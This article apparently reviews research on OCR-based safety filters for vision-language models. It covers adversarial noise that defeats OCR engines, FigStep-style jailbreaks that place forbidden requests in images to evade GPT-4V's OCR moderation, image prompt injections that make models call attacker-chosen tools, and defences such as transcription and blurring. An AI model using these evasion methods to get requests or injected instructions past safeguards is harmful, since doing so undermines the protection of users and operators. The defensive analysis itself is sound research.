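| Change to the image | Original engine: chosen text | Original engine: any error | Tesseract: chosen text | Tesseract: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 92.4% | 93.7% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
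| Noise in the shape of a watermark | 60.8% | 61.4% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Noise along the edges of letters | 87.3% | 88.0% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
| Visible watermark plus noise | 55.1% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Visible watermark alone | – | 37.9% | – | 17.1% |

The noise nearly always made Tesseract misread the text but seldom made it output the chosen text. Some of this may be untargeted transfer. But in two of the rows Tesseract made more errors than the engine the noise was made for, which suggests that it reads noisy images poorly in general. Chen and Xu mentioned this possibility but didn't report results for the obvious control, random noise of the same strength.

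Transfer also varied between text detectors, the networks that find the text before another network reads it. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, wanted to stop people from copying paid web pages with OCR. They calculated a small background pattern against a detector called CRAFT, repeated it like wallpaper behind the text, and left the letters unchanged. The pattern is a visible texture. This is how much of the text each detector still found, compared with the clean page:

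| Text detector | Lighter pattern | Darker pattern |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, the original target | 3% | 0% |
| EasyOCR | 37% | 17% |
| PSENet | 55% | 30% |
| DBNet | 83% | 68% |

EasyOCR is based on CRAFT, which may be why the pattern transferred to it better than to PSENet or DBNet. DBNet still found most of the text but also marked many blank areas as text. Two commercial services, from Alibaba and Baidu, located most of the characters in the examples shown but misspelled many words.

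### Resizing and compression

Noise has to survive any processing of the image before the engine reads it. Deng and colleagues included random resizing in their calculation, and the lighter pattern still hid about 71% of the text from CRAFT when they shrank the page to 60% of its size. It hid about 79% under the strongest JPEG compression they tried.

Chen and Xu's noise lost more of its ability to produce the chosen text. Strong JPEG compression cut the share of images read as that text from 92.4% to 38.6% for noise over the whole image, and from 60.8% to 46.2% for noise in the shape of a watermark. The engine still misread 69% and 55% of the images, respectively. One kind of blur prevented almost all the chosen readings, but it wouldn't help a filter because it damaged the letters so badly that the engine misread nearly everything.

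These operations can also unintentionally cause the filter and the VLM to read the same image differently. A VLM may shrink an image that the filter's engine reads at full size. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels and may remove the noise that defeated the engine, in which case the target model would get a cleaner image than the filter did.

### The missing joint test

Adversarial noise can also mislead VLMs. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) calculated noise to change the answers that two document models, Donut and Pix2Struct, gave about invoices. Both models answer questions from the image without a separate OCR engine. The team assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model and the question. Even noise calculated over several questions at once did not seem to work for new questions about the same document. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) describes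 nearly invisible noise that made six multimodal models refuse to analyse a picture, again with full access to each model.

Pintore and colleagues left transfer to other models for later work, and *Leave My Images Alone* did not cover attacks made without access to the model's weights. None of the studies described here gave the same noisy images to both an OCR engine and a general VLM, and a search of preprints found no other study that did. Transfer has been tested from one OCR engine or detector to another, with results ranging from almost no transfer to a great deal.

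Noise could still plausibly break an OCR engine without affecting the vision-language model behind it, because the attacker calculates the noise against the engine's weights, keeps it faint, and doesn't need it to disturb anything else. It could still disturb the model by accident, so only a test of both on the same images, with each one's real resizing and compression, would show how often the engine misreads text that the model can read. The test should also include random noise of equal strength, since otherwise a success may only mean that the engine reads noisy images poorly.

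An attacker may not need to calculate adversarial noise. A plain watermark made Calamari-OCR misread most words set in Courier, and *AIRRI* (2026) reports that structured visual changes disrupted text extraction more than localised pixel distortions did.

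## OpenAI's OCR check on images sent to GPT-4V, and later tests of such checks

Research on adversarial noise mostly tests an OCR engine on its own. In a working service, the engine is one of several safeguards, so when a forbidden request fails, an outsider often can't tell which one stopped it. This is true of OpenAI's OCR check on images sent to GPT-4V.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model's safety report, describes the check in two sentences. OpenAI ran images through an OCR tool and calculated moderation scores for the extracted text, in addition to checking what the user typed. A moderation score is a classifier's confidence that a text belongs to a forbidden category, such as hate or violence. The check was meant to stop people from bypassing the text safeguards by putting a forbidden question in an image.

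OpenAI didn't name the OCR tool, give the score at which the check took effect, or report how often it made mistakes. It also didn't explain what happened after a high score. The check may have blocked the request before GPT-4V answered, or only flagged it for later action, which is how the card describes the use of moderation classifiers on typed text.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI wrote that placing a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training) in an image makes it "infeasible to use text-based heuristic methods" to search for it, and that the company had to rely on the visual system itself. An OCR filter is meant to make text-based methods usable again by extracting the text first. OpenAI evidently didn't expect the filter to be enough, since it described the filter as "one mitigation".

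OpenAI also trained GPT-4V itself to refuse requests for illicit advice, using written requests in which it had replaced up to two phrases with pictures. In internal tests after this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI also turned forbidden text prompts into screenshots, and the model and its "refusal system" together refused all of them. In the system card, OpenAI doesn't specify whether the refusal system included the OCR check or report a result for the check alone.

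The card reports that GPT-4V sometimes missed characters or merged two labels that were close together, so the OCR tool may have correctly read some text that the model misread. OpenAI also tested GPT-4V on CAPTCHAs. Running the OCR tool on the same CAPTCHAs would have allowed a direct comparison, but the card gives no CAPTCHA score for either the tool or the model.

### An outside measurement

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) rendered forbidden requests as plain black text on a white background and sent the images to several models with a harmless typed message. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of several tries produced an answer that broke the rules. With five tries per request, the success rate averaged 82.5% across six open models. On GPT-4V it was 34%, even with ten tries. They attributed the lower rate to OpenAI's OCR check.

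GPT-4V's own refusals could explain much of the drop. Gong and colleagues also typed the questions in directly, which involves no OCR, and GPT-4V already did much better than the open models:

| Model | Typed question | Request in a plain image | Image rate divided by typed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, average | 44.8% | 82.5% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4V | 18% | 34% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 48% | 1.7 |

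Moving the request into a picture nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-4V and had about the same effect on the open models, which had no OCR check. So GPT-4V's 34% is roughly what we would expect from a model that refuses more often in general. The comparison is crude, because the open models answered 500 questions while the GPT-4V figures seem to come from only 50, which would mean 17 successes with images and 9 with typed text. OpenAI also had a text check on typed questions, so we can't conclude from the table that checking text did nothing.

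In the same study, Gong and colleagues also built their own OCR filter from EasyOCR and OpenAI's public moderation service, which flagged only 30% of the extracted text. If OpenAI's internal check had blocked the same share of requests, up to 70% could still have succeeded, but only 34% did. At least 36% of all requests would then have passed the check and failed for another reason, most likely because GPT-4V refused or gave a useless answer. However, OpenAI may have used a better OCR tool or a stricter threshold, and the check could then account for more of the failures.

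The attack succeeded more often after Gong and colleagues changed how the text was presented. They took this as a sign that the OCR check had been blocking it, but the change could also have made GPT-4V less likely to refuse.

Results from the separate tries could have helped distinguish the two explanations. An OCR check would probably give the same image the same score every time, while a model's answers vary between tries. If a request succeeded in three tries out of ten, it must have passed the check, and the model probably caused the seven failures. If a request failed all ten times, either the check or the model could have been responsible. Gong and colleagues didn't publish how many tries succeeded for each request to GPT-4V. OpenAI could settle the question more directly by running the same images with the check on and off.

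### Reading the words and judging them

The home-made filter in *FigStep* failed mainly at the second step, classifying the extracted text. EasyOCR had an average detection rate of 89% on the plain images, so better OCR could have recovered at most the missing 11%. But Llama 2, a language model from Meta, classified only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged the 30% mentioned above. The images contained short phrases, which may have given a classifier little information.

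Other tests confirm that OCR works well on undisguised text. In *DIVA*, Song, Tang and colleagues (2026) overlaid a single word on each of a set of pictures, and EasyOCR found the word in every one. Its output was identical after the team added pixel noise calculated to change the behaviour of a vision-language model. This comes close to the joint test that research on adversarial noise has lacked, but the noise was made for the model rather than the OCR engine, and the team didn't check whether the model still read the word correctly.

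Layout matters more, at least for images generated by a program. In *TY=>0*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) checked the output of a commercial image generator with EasyOCR and a text classifier called Llama Guard. This check caught 91% of the harmful images with an ordinary text layout, but far fewer of those with altered layouts that people could still read.

EasyOCR found every listed word in Song and colleagues' test, but they didn't consider it a practical defence because they expected a keyword list to block large numbers of innocent images too. The listed words included "beat" and "steal", which also appear on concert posters and in shop windows. Song and colleagues didn't measure how many false alarms the list would cause.

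A small false-alarm rate can be a serious problem because forbidden images are presumably rare. Suppose a service receives a million images that contain text, and 1,000 of them contain forbidden text. A check that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 forbidden images and 9,990 allowed ones, so only about one in twelve flagged images would contain forbidden text.

### A moderation model that accepts images

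A safety model can also judge an image without first transcribing its text. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced such a model, built on GPT-4o, for developers to use in their own products. If the guard model and the target model are both VLMs, they might read an image more similarly than an OCR engine and a VLM would.

OpenAI's model covers only some categories for images, however. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, its guide for developers, seven of the thirteen categories apply to text only. They include hate, harassment and "illicit", the category for advice on committing crimes. The guide's example of illicit text is the phrase "how to shoplift". A developer who submits those words as text can expect a high illicit score. A picture of the same words, submitted alone, should score 0. (In the guide's own sample output for a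 film frame, the illicit score is about 0.0005 and not exactly 0, but the output also marks the category as not applied to the image.)

Even with the new model, a developer who wants to check a picture for text in these categories, such as illicit text, therefore still has to extract the text and submit it separately, which amounts to building an OCR filter.

The other six categories, which cover self-harm, sexual content and violence, do accept images. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the model judges words written in a picture or only what the picture shows. Neither the guide nor a longer document, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), mentions OCR, so they don't show whether OpenAI still runs an OCR check on images sent to its own chat models.

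The longer document gives accuracy figures, but only for text. Each is the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, recall is the share of texts in the category that the model flags, and the curve plots one against the other as the flagging threshold changes. A perfect classifier scores 1. OpenAI reported 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores depend on how common each category is in the test data, so they can't be converted into false-alarm rates for a real service. But they show that an OCR filter built on this model would make mistakes, and more in some categories than in others, even if the OCR engine read all text correctly.

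Image guards from other developers may handle text better. ShieldGemma-2, for instance, caught most of the unsafe images in the small test of the child-safety product KidsNanny. Companies also use VLMs to moderate images for human viewers, who can sometimes read text that the VLM misses.

### Checking the answer as well

OpenAI's guide also says developers can request moderation scores for the model's answer as well as for the input. The answer is already text, so checking it doesn't require OCR. If the OCR filter misses a forbidden question in an image and the VLM answers it, moderation of the answer may still detect the forbidden content.

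The model generates its answer whatever the scores are, and the developer has to decide how to act on them. If the application displays the answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete, when the user may already have read it. The developer can hold the answer back until the scores arrive, but then the user has to wait.

Checking the answer also works less well if the attacker wants the model to do something that looks ordinary, such as making a payment to the wrong account, which involves no hateful or violent language. According to the guide, moderation covers the details a model passes to an outside tool, such as a payment program, when they appear in the conversation. But the classifier checks for harmful content and has no category for an action the user didn't request.

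### A vision-language model as the transcriber

In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in a document or image to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's, usually so that it takes actions the user did not request. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested several defences against it, including some that used extracted text.

They gave three commercial models 100 images, mostly scanned documents, each with an ordinary question from a user and an instruction from an attacker added to the image. An attack succeeded only if the model called the exact tool the attacker had chosen, with exactly the right details. In the OCR-based defences, a smaller VLM, GPT-5-mini, first transcribed the text in the image. The main model then received the user's question, the image and the transcription. These are the attack success rates for the three models:

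| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data, no transcription | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Image shrunk to half size and enlarged again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Transcription without the suspicious text | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning not to follow instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
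| Full transcription, labelled as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Removing the suspicious text from the transcription helped the least of the three OCR-based methods. The main model still received the original image, as it would with an ordinary OCR filter, so it could read the attacker's instruction there.

The best variant overall left the attacker's instruction in the transcription but added a label telling the main model not to follow anything in it. An instruction to treat text in images as data, without any transcription, lowered the rates to 36%, 11% and 14%. With the full transcription and its label, the rates were 15, 5 and 9 percentage points lower still. It is hard to know how much the transcription itself contributed, because the wording of the two instructions also differed and Chen and colleagues didn't test a full transcription without a label.

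The more important limitation is that they created the attack images against undefended models and reused them to test the defences, so the attacker had no chance to adapt. This probably matters a great deal, because in the same study the success rate against both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 6% to 47% when the attacker could adjust the images to the model's responses. The low rates in the last row show that the defence stopped attacks designed for undefended models, but an attacker who knew about the transcription might do much better.

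Such an attacker could also target GPT-5-mini itself, because it is a language model and can follow instructions in an image, which a traditional OCR engine can misread but not follow. If text in the image caused GPT-5-mini to omit or add a line, the main model would receive a false transcription. Full transcription is safer than filtered transcription in one respect, because GPT-5-mini doesn't have to select lines to remove, but it still has to copy every line accurately.

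Chen and colleagues didn't report how accurately GPT-5-mini transcribed the images, so their results don't show how well it reads compared with the main models. They also didn't report the false-alarm rate, the cost of the extra model, or how well the defended models answered users' real questions. False alarms could be common with paperwork, which is full of legitimate instructions. A form may tell the reader to sign on page two and return it by Friday, and a user who wants help with the form needs the model to take those instructions seriously. The defence also adds time and expense, because a second model must process every image before the main one can start.

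### Blurring suspicious text

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a defence that changes the image, unlike the OCR-based defences in *Repeat-After-Me*. They studied smart glasses, whose wearers may ask a VLM where the exit is or whether the path ahead is safe. Someone who puts up a misleading printed message nearby can influence the answer.

Their defence uses EasyOCR to find the text in a photograph. A language model then scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an attacker's instruction. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program blurs that part of the image before the VLM receives it. Text on an ordinary sign should score below the threshold and so remain readable.

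Li and colleagues tested this on 12 models and six kinds of attack, with photographs taken through Meta's smart glasses. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, such as the wrong direction to an exit. The average success rate across all 72 combinations of model and attack fell from about 27% to about 3%. The improvement was largest where the models had been most vulnerable. For instance, blurring lowered the success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B from 100% to between 11% and 16% in three kinds of attack. The highest remaining rate was 23%, for Claude Sonnet on questions about whether the way ahead was safe. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/26, so each is probably based on 26 photographs, and 23% would be six of them.

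A false alarm does less damage in this system than in a filter that rejects the whole image, because the user loses only one patch of text. That patch could still be the one the user needed, such as a warning on a door. Li and colleagues described the effect on normal use as limited but gave no figure for it, and called the system a prototype. They didn't report a test against an attacker who knew about the blurring.

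They also tried to correct the disturbance inside the VLM by comparing the visual encoder's outputs for the original and blurred photographs. On the two models they tested, this gave the same success rates for wrong directions as blurring alone. The method needs the blurred copy, so it too depends on EasyOCR.

A message that EasyOCR misses or misreads may still reach the VLM unblurred. A stricter version could blur any text that EasyOCR detects but can't read with confidence. But it would also hide worn street signs and handwritten notices, which are among the things a person with poor eyesight might most need the glasses to read.

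## AIRRI: the same distorted pages read by three OCR systems

The outside tests of OCR checks mostly used EasyOCR, so they can't show how much a failure depends on the engine. *AIRRI*, an October 2026 project at the University of Rhode Island, tested three OCR systems on the same distorted pages: the older engines Tesseract and EasyOCR, and GOT-OCR2, a small VLM specialised for OCR. Its developers want school assignments that students can read but software can't easily extract, a goal unrelated to moderation.

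### Keeping text away from software

Publishers and teachers also have reasons to hide text from programs. Deng and colleagues made their background pattern to stop people from copying paid web pages. *ExpShield*, a 2024 proposal, uses invisible characters and hidden text to protect web text from crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk. The page looks the same on the screen.

In *DoPE*, Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) protected exams by hiding altered questions in PDFs and web pages. A student sees the real question, but a chatbot processing the uploaded file receives a different one. With the best settings for each model, chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic refused or gave unusable answers on 96.3% of exams on average. *Integrity Shield* (2026) describes similar hidden marks that help a teacher estimate how much of an answer came from AI.

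Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that a screenshot defeats most of this, because it captures only the visible page. The Rhode Island team distorts the visible page, so a screenshot captures the distortion too. Their method is aimed at a student who takes a screenshot, runs OCR on it and pastes the text into a chatbot. If the OCR fails, the student has to type out the assignment. That is a modest obstacle, since Shekhar and colleagues found that retyping a 20-question exam took about 18 minutes.

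### The pages and the scoring

The team collected nine university assignments, seven in English and two in history, each 220 to 1,122 words long. They also used a public set of reading passages for American eighth and twelfth graders (roughly 13 and 17 years old). A web browser rendered each text as a clean image and as a distorted one.

The typographic changes altered the spacing and varied the opacity of letters, making some paler than others. The image-level changes added stripes or specks. The team describes the main test as combining all of these, but its published settings have the specks turned off and the line spacing at its default. The distorted pages therefore had wider gaps between letters and words, uneven opacity and slanting stripes.

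GOT-OCR2 reads such a page quite differently from the older engines. It resizes the page to a square, compresses it into 256 image tokens and uses a language model with 500 million parameters to write out the text (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *General OCR Theory*). GOT-OCR2 is tiny by the standards of 2026, but its language model could in principle fill in damaged words.

Unusually, the team removed all spaces before calculating the character error rate (CER) but needed them for the word error rate (WER). If an engine reads "fresh bread sold here" as "freshbread soldhere", the CER is 0% and the WER is 100%.

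### Two sets of pages, two rankings

| OCR system and measure | Assignments, clean | Assignments, distorted | Passages, clean | Passages, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract, CER | 2.3% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 38.8% |
| EasyOCR, CER | 6.9% | 55.9% | 7.3% | 81.1% |
| GOT-OCR2, CER | 30.7% | 48.1% | 0.8% | 90.4% |
| Tesseract, WER | 10.7% | 100.0% | 2.6% | 99.9% |
| EasyOCR, WER | 24.9% | 96.7% | 24.8% | 97.0% |
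| GOT-OCR2, WER | 63.3% | 61.9% | 6.9% | 91.5% |

As one might expect, Tesseract seems to have failed completely on the assignments and the newer system to have held up best. On the reading passages, the order of the character error rates reverses. GOT-OCR2's rate rose from near zero to 90.4%, while Tesseract's reached only 38.8%.

GOT-OCR2's results on the clean assignments are questionable. It misread 30.7% of the characters there but only 0.8% in the clean passages. Wei and colleagues reported an edit distance of just 0.035 on dense English pages, counted in words. In the Rhode Island team's own noise experiment, GOT-OCR2 also read whole assignment pages with a CER close to zero, although a few lines contained faint noise. The assignments were evidently not too hard for it, so the trouble probably lay in how the main test drew the pages or passed them to the model. If so, the 17-point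 rise after distortion is weak evidence of how robust GOT-OCR2 is.

A few failed transcriptions could also have distorted the average. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five VLMs with traditional OCR on Ancient Greek and Arabic books and found that only the VLMs sometimes got stuck repeating text. With only nine assignments, one page on which GOT-OCR2 produced nothing useful would add about 11 percentage points to the average, and a long repetition would add more. This would fit the AIRRI team's observation that GOT-OCR2 read some distorted assignments better than the clean versions.

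The wider word gaps on the distorted assignments may explain why GOT-OCR2's WER fell slightly while its CER rose. They may have helped it separate the words even as the stripes spoiled the letters. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) reports a test on 60 noisy clinical documents in which GOT-OCR2 had a CER of 10.1% but a WER of 39.5%, because it sometimes dropped or added spaces. Tesseract had a higher CER, 18.9%, but a lower WER, 27.6%. The Rhode Island team suggested that GOT-OCR2 may have divided the distorted text differently, but didn't isolate the cause.

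Tesseract's scores suggest that it failed in two different ways. On the assignments, it probably returned nothing, unless the team capped the scores at 100%. An empty transcription scores exactly 100% on both measures, whereas gibberish usually matches a few letters by chance. On the passages, Tesseract found the text and recovered most of the letters but almost none of the words. If the wrong letters had been randomly distributed, about 9% of five-letter words would have been read correctly, for a WER of about 91%. The actual WER of 99.9% suggests that Tesseract also got the spaces wrong, as might be expected on pages with stretched spacing.

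A small difference in layout might be enough to make an OCR engine return no text instead of a poor reading. The study is too small to show which engine handles distortion best, but it shows that engines can produce vastly different output from the same page. A filter built on Tesseract would have passed distorted assignments from which EasyOCR still extracted a good deal of text.

### Stripes, specks and noise

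The team also applied some of the changes separately, at four strengths. Averaged over the assignments, strengths and OCR systems, stripes raised the CER by 35.9 percentage points, uneven opacity by 6.3 and specks by 4.0. Stripes cross the letters and break up their shapes, much like the strokes that defeated SpamAssassin's plug-in in 2007. Opacity made a substantial difference only at the highest strength, which also made the text noticeably harder for people to read. The team didn't publish these averages for each OCR system, so it's unclear whether stripes also caused most of GOT-OCR2's errors.

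A separate experiment used decision-based noise, which can be created using only the text the OCR system returns. The program tries a pattern of pixel changes, checks whether the transcription changes, and searches for a weaker pattern that still changes it. The team altered only selected lines. At the highest noise level, the best method raised the CER on those lines to about 50% for Tesseract and EasyOCR and 58% for GOT-OCR2. But with the faintest noise, GOT-OCR2 already misread about 20% of the characters when given these lines on their own, against 4% to 5% for the other two, so the stronger noise increased its error rate by less. Creating the noise often took thousands of queries, and the team considered stripes and spacing far more practical for teachers.

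### What ChatGPT could do with the extracted text

In July 2026 the team pasted each transcription of the nine assignments into ChatGPT and asked it to complete the assignment. They gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, so the maximum for each OCR system was 18. These are the points that correspond to the published percentages:

| Source of the text | Clean pages | Distorted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 17 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
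| EasyOCR | 17 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| GOT-OCR2 | 16 of 18 | 10 of 18 |

EasyOCR got nearly every word wrong, judging by its WER, but ChatGPT still scored 14 points using its output. GOT-OCR2 had lower error rates on the same pages, but its output was less useful. Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, found a similar mismatch when they used two OCR systems to answer questions about blurred images. The system with the lower CER (42% against 46%) led to fewer correct answers (42.8% against 57.5%). Losing a product name or a number does more harm than many small errors elsewhere.

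An OCR filter may therefore still work with a bad transcription if a capable language model judges it. A keyword list would miss nearly everything in EasyOCR's output, but a language model that can complete an assignment from such text could probably also recognise what the text is about.

The results are less encouraging for teachers, because a student who tried all three OCR systems could have kept at least 14 of the 18 points. The student could also clean up the image first, which the team didn't test. *SEOYUN* (Kwon, 2026) proposes exam pages that resist camera glasses, mainly through printed requests that AI systems not answer. It argues that if some processing step restores everything a model needs from the original page, a model that ignores the request will answer as if the page were unprotected. No page design can therefore guarantee protection against every model and every kind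 of processing, but the argument doesn't show that such a step is easy to find. Stripes may damage letters beyond repair, and Kwon has no measurements yet.

### Can students read the pages?

The evidence on human readers comes from interviews with four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology. The team showed them the designs at various strengths and asked how these might affect reading speed and comprehension, but did not measure either.

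All four experts found vertical stripes readable and diagonal stripes unreadable, especially for skimming. They accepted uneven opacity at half strength, which one compared to a printer running out of ink. But the main test used slanting stripes and slightly more variation in opacity than the experts had accepted, so its highest error rates come from pages they might well have rejected. The team called vertical stripes the hardest of its stripe designs for machines to read, but didn't publish separate error rates for different angles.

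Turning assignments into pictures also creates a problem for blind students, whose screen readers need digital text. Without it, they depend on OCR, which the distortion is meant to defeat. The school would have to give these students an ordinary copy, which others could then share.

### Giving the picture to the model

ChatGPT received only OCR-extracted text in this study, so the results show that OCR systems disagree but don't show that a general VLM can read what they miss. Uploading the same nine images directly to ChatGPT would have tested this, and would also have been easier for a student than running OCR first.

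CAPTCHAs offer some evidence of how well vision-language models read distorted text. In *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025), GPT-4o solved 77% of the simplest text CAPTCHAs, 70% of those with noise, and 37% of those with both noise and overlapping letters. Newer models do better. In *COGNITION* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that multimodal models could reliably solve recognition-based CAPTCHAs at about the cost and speed of a person. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that current chatbots have little difficulty with distorted text.

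Results on homework problems are similar. In *Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap*, Burger, Trotter and colleagues (2026) gave four VLMs seven problems that combined a short text with a circuit diagram. The models answered 21 of 28 correctly from the clean images. When the team distorted only the text, the models answered 24 correctly with noise, lines and warping, 21 with simulated photocopying, and 19 with all the distortions combined. Some models solved problems that people could no longer read. The sample is very small, and a circuit diagram reveals much of the question, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model read every word.

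Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, come closer to a joint test. They asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash questions about documents, receipts, signs and other text images, once with the image and once with only a transcription by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, an OCR-specialised VLM. The distortions included blur, warping and artificial snow. Under the most damaging condition for each method, GPT-5.1 kept 88% of its clean accuracy with the image and 75% with the transcription, while Gemini 3 Flash kept 93% and 80%. Direct reading was more robust for both models, but the study compared answers, not transcriptions, and a transcription also loses some of the layout.

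Training the OCR systems can reverse that advantage. On the blurred images that Vatsi and colleagues used, a small VLM answered 38.0% of the questions correctly when it read the images directly. It answered 32.5% correctly with text from PaddleOCR and 28.0% with text from a system that combined TrOCR with the team's own text detector. After the team trained both OCR systems on blurred text, the VLM's accuracy rose to 42.8% with PaddleOCR and 57.5% with the TrOCR system.

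VLMs also can't read everything that people can. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that they often fail on words that have been cut up or overlapped, and *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) found that they often fail on fonts with two layers of text. The closest match to the Rhode Island stripes is in *ArmorOCR* (2026), which tested models on 100 images of text under crosshatching, checkerboards and dashed lines, all confirmed as readable by people. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM, answered 4% of the questions correctly, and a model trained specially for such images answered 58%. The target model may therefore also misread a striped page that Tesseract misreads.

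## FaithC4: misspelled words that OCR copies and vision-language models correct

A misspelled word can get past a filter even when every letter is clearly printed. If a notice contains the typo "prbolem", an OCR engine that copies the letters returns "prbolem", which doesn't match "problem" in a keyword list. A VLM may use its language prior to recover the intended word.

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues published FaithC4, a benchmark that measures how often OCR systems and vision-language models copy misspelled words and how often they correct them.

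### Pages with deliberate mistakes

The team made 1,455 single-page documents from web page passages (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean). They changed about 5% of the characters and printed the text in clean 9-point type. The correct transcription keeps the misspellings, so a system that fixes them makes an error.

FaithC4 contains text altered in three ways. Scrambling shuffles the inner letters of a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Look-alike substitution gives "stsndord", and random substitution gives "xkpmewqi". The Chinese text isn't scrambled, because it has no spaces to mark where words begin and end. On the English pages, each method changed between 4% and 8% of the words.

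The 15 systems were eight general VLMs, five OCR-specialised VLMs and two traditional engines, Tesseract and the open-source docTR. The general VLMs received an instruction to extract all the text, with no mention of spelling mistakes. These are some of the results for English, with the last three columns showing the rise in word error rate (WER) in percentage points:

| System | Class | WER on clean pages | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
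|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.31% | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.55% | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised | 0.16% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| olmOCR-2 | OCR-specialised | 0.25% | 3.42 | 2.48 | 0.76 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.34% | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 0.22% | 2.29 | 1.95 | 0.81 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 1.38% | 6.90 | 6.77 | 3.21 |

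Traditional OCR lost less than 0.8 points, OCR-specialised VLMs lost between 0.1 and 3.4, and general VLMs lost up to 6.9. But the classes overlap a good deal. Gemini-3-Flash lost as little as the traditional engines, and olmOCR-2 lost more than most general models.

Lee and colleagues report the same order of classes in Chinese and Korean, but their figures support it less strongly. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B made slightly fewer errors on altered pages than on clean ones, while Tesseract made slightly more. In Korean, random substitution lowered Tesseract's accuracy the most, but Tesseract had already misread 40% of the words on the clean pages.

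### How often the readers restored a word

A rise in WER doesn't prove that a system corrected any words, since the system may have misread some letters. The team therefore counted how often each system's errors on scrambled English words were the original, correctly spelled word. These restored words made up 0% of the errors for Tesseract, docTR and Gemini-3-Flash, 27% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for olmOCR-2.

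It would be easy to take these for shares of all scrambled words, but they cover only the words that a system misread, and most systems misread few. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all scrambled words that each system restored:

| System | Scrambled words misread | Misreadings that restored the original | Restored, out of all scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
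| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 1.2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2 | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

olmOCR-2 restored about 3 scrambled words in 100 and copied about 95 exactly. Unlike traditional engines, VLMs sometimes correct misspellings when they transcribe a page, but in most cases both return the same misspelled string.

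These rates may be somewhat too low. Scrambling also appeared to cause errors in words that the team had left unchanged. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on unchanged words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%, and since those words fill most of the page, they account for about nine-tenths of the model's errors. Lee and colleagues conclude that a few misspellings disrupt the reading of a whole page. But when they asked the same model to read one highlighted word at a time, it failed to copy 31% of the scrambled words, compared with 4% on full pages. The difference between the tasks may be the whole explanation. The scoring program may also have sometimes attributed an error on a scrambled word to its neighbour when it aligned the transcription with the true text.

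### Inside Qwen3-VL-4B

The highlighted words came from an experiment on where in a model the correction happens. It covered only Qwen3-VL-4B and English. The team marked one word on each page in yellow and asked the model to reply with only that word. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of the words with look-alike letters. It restored none of the random strings, which contain too little of the original word to recover.

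Qwen3-VL-4B has 36 layers, each of which revises the vectors that represent the input. At every fourth layer and the last one, the team measured the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the misspelled and original pages, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity stayed above 0.999 up to layer 12 and then fell. At the last layer it averaged 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alike letters and 0.32 for random letters.

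They also measured attention, the weight the model gives each part of the input when it computes its answer. In some early and late layers, a scrambled word received about twice as much attention as the correctly spelled one. Too little attention to the misspelled letters is therefore unlikely to be why the model restores words.

Similarity at the last layer was a much better guide to which words the model restored. The team divided the scrambled words into four groups by how close the two vectors were, and 19 of the 20 restored words fell in the closest group. The model restored nearly one in five of the words in that group. The published rate for the group is 4.66% because the team divided by the number of words in all four groups. The model restored none of the words in the half of the sample where the vectors had moved furthest apart.

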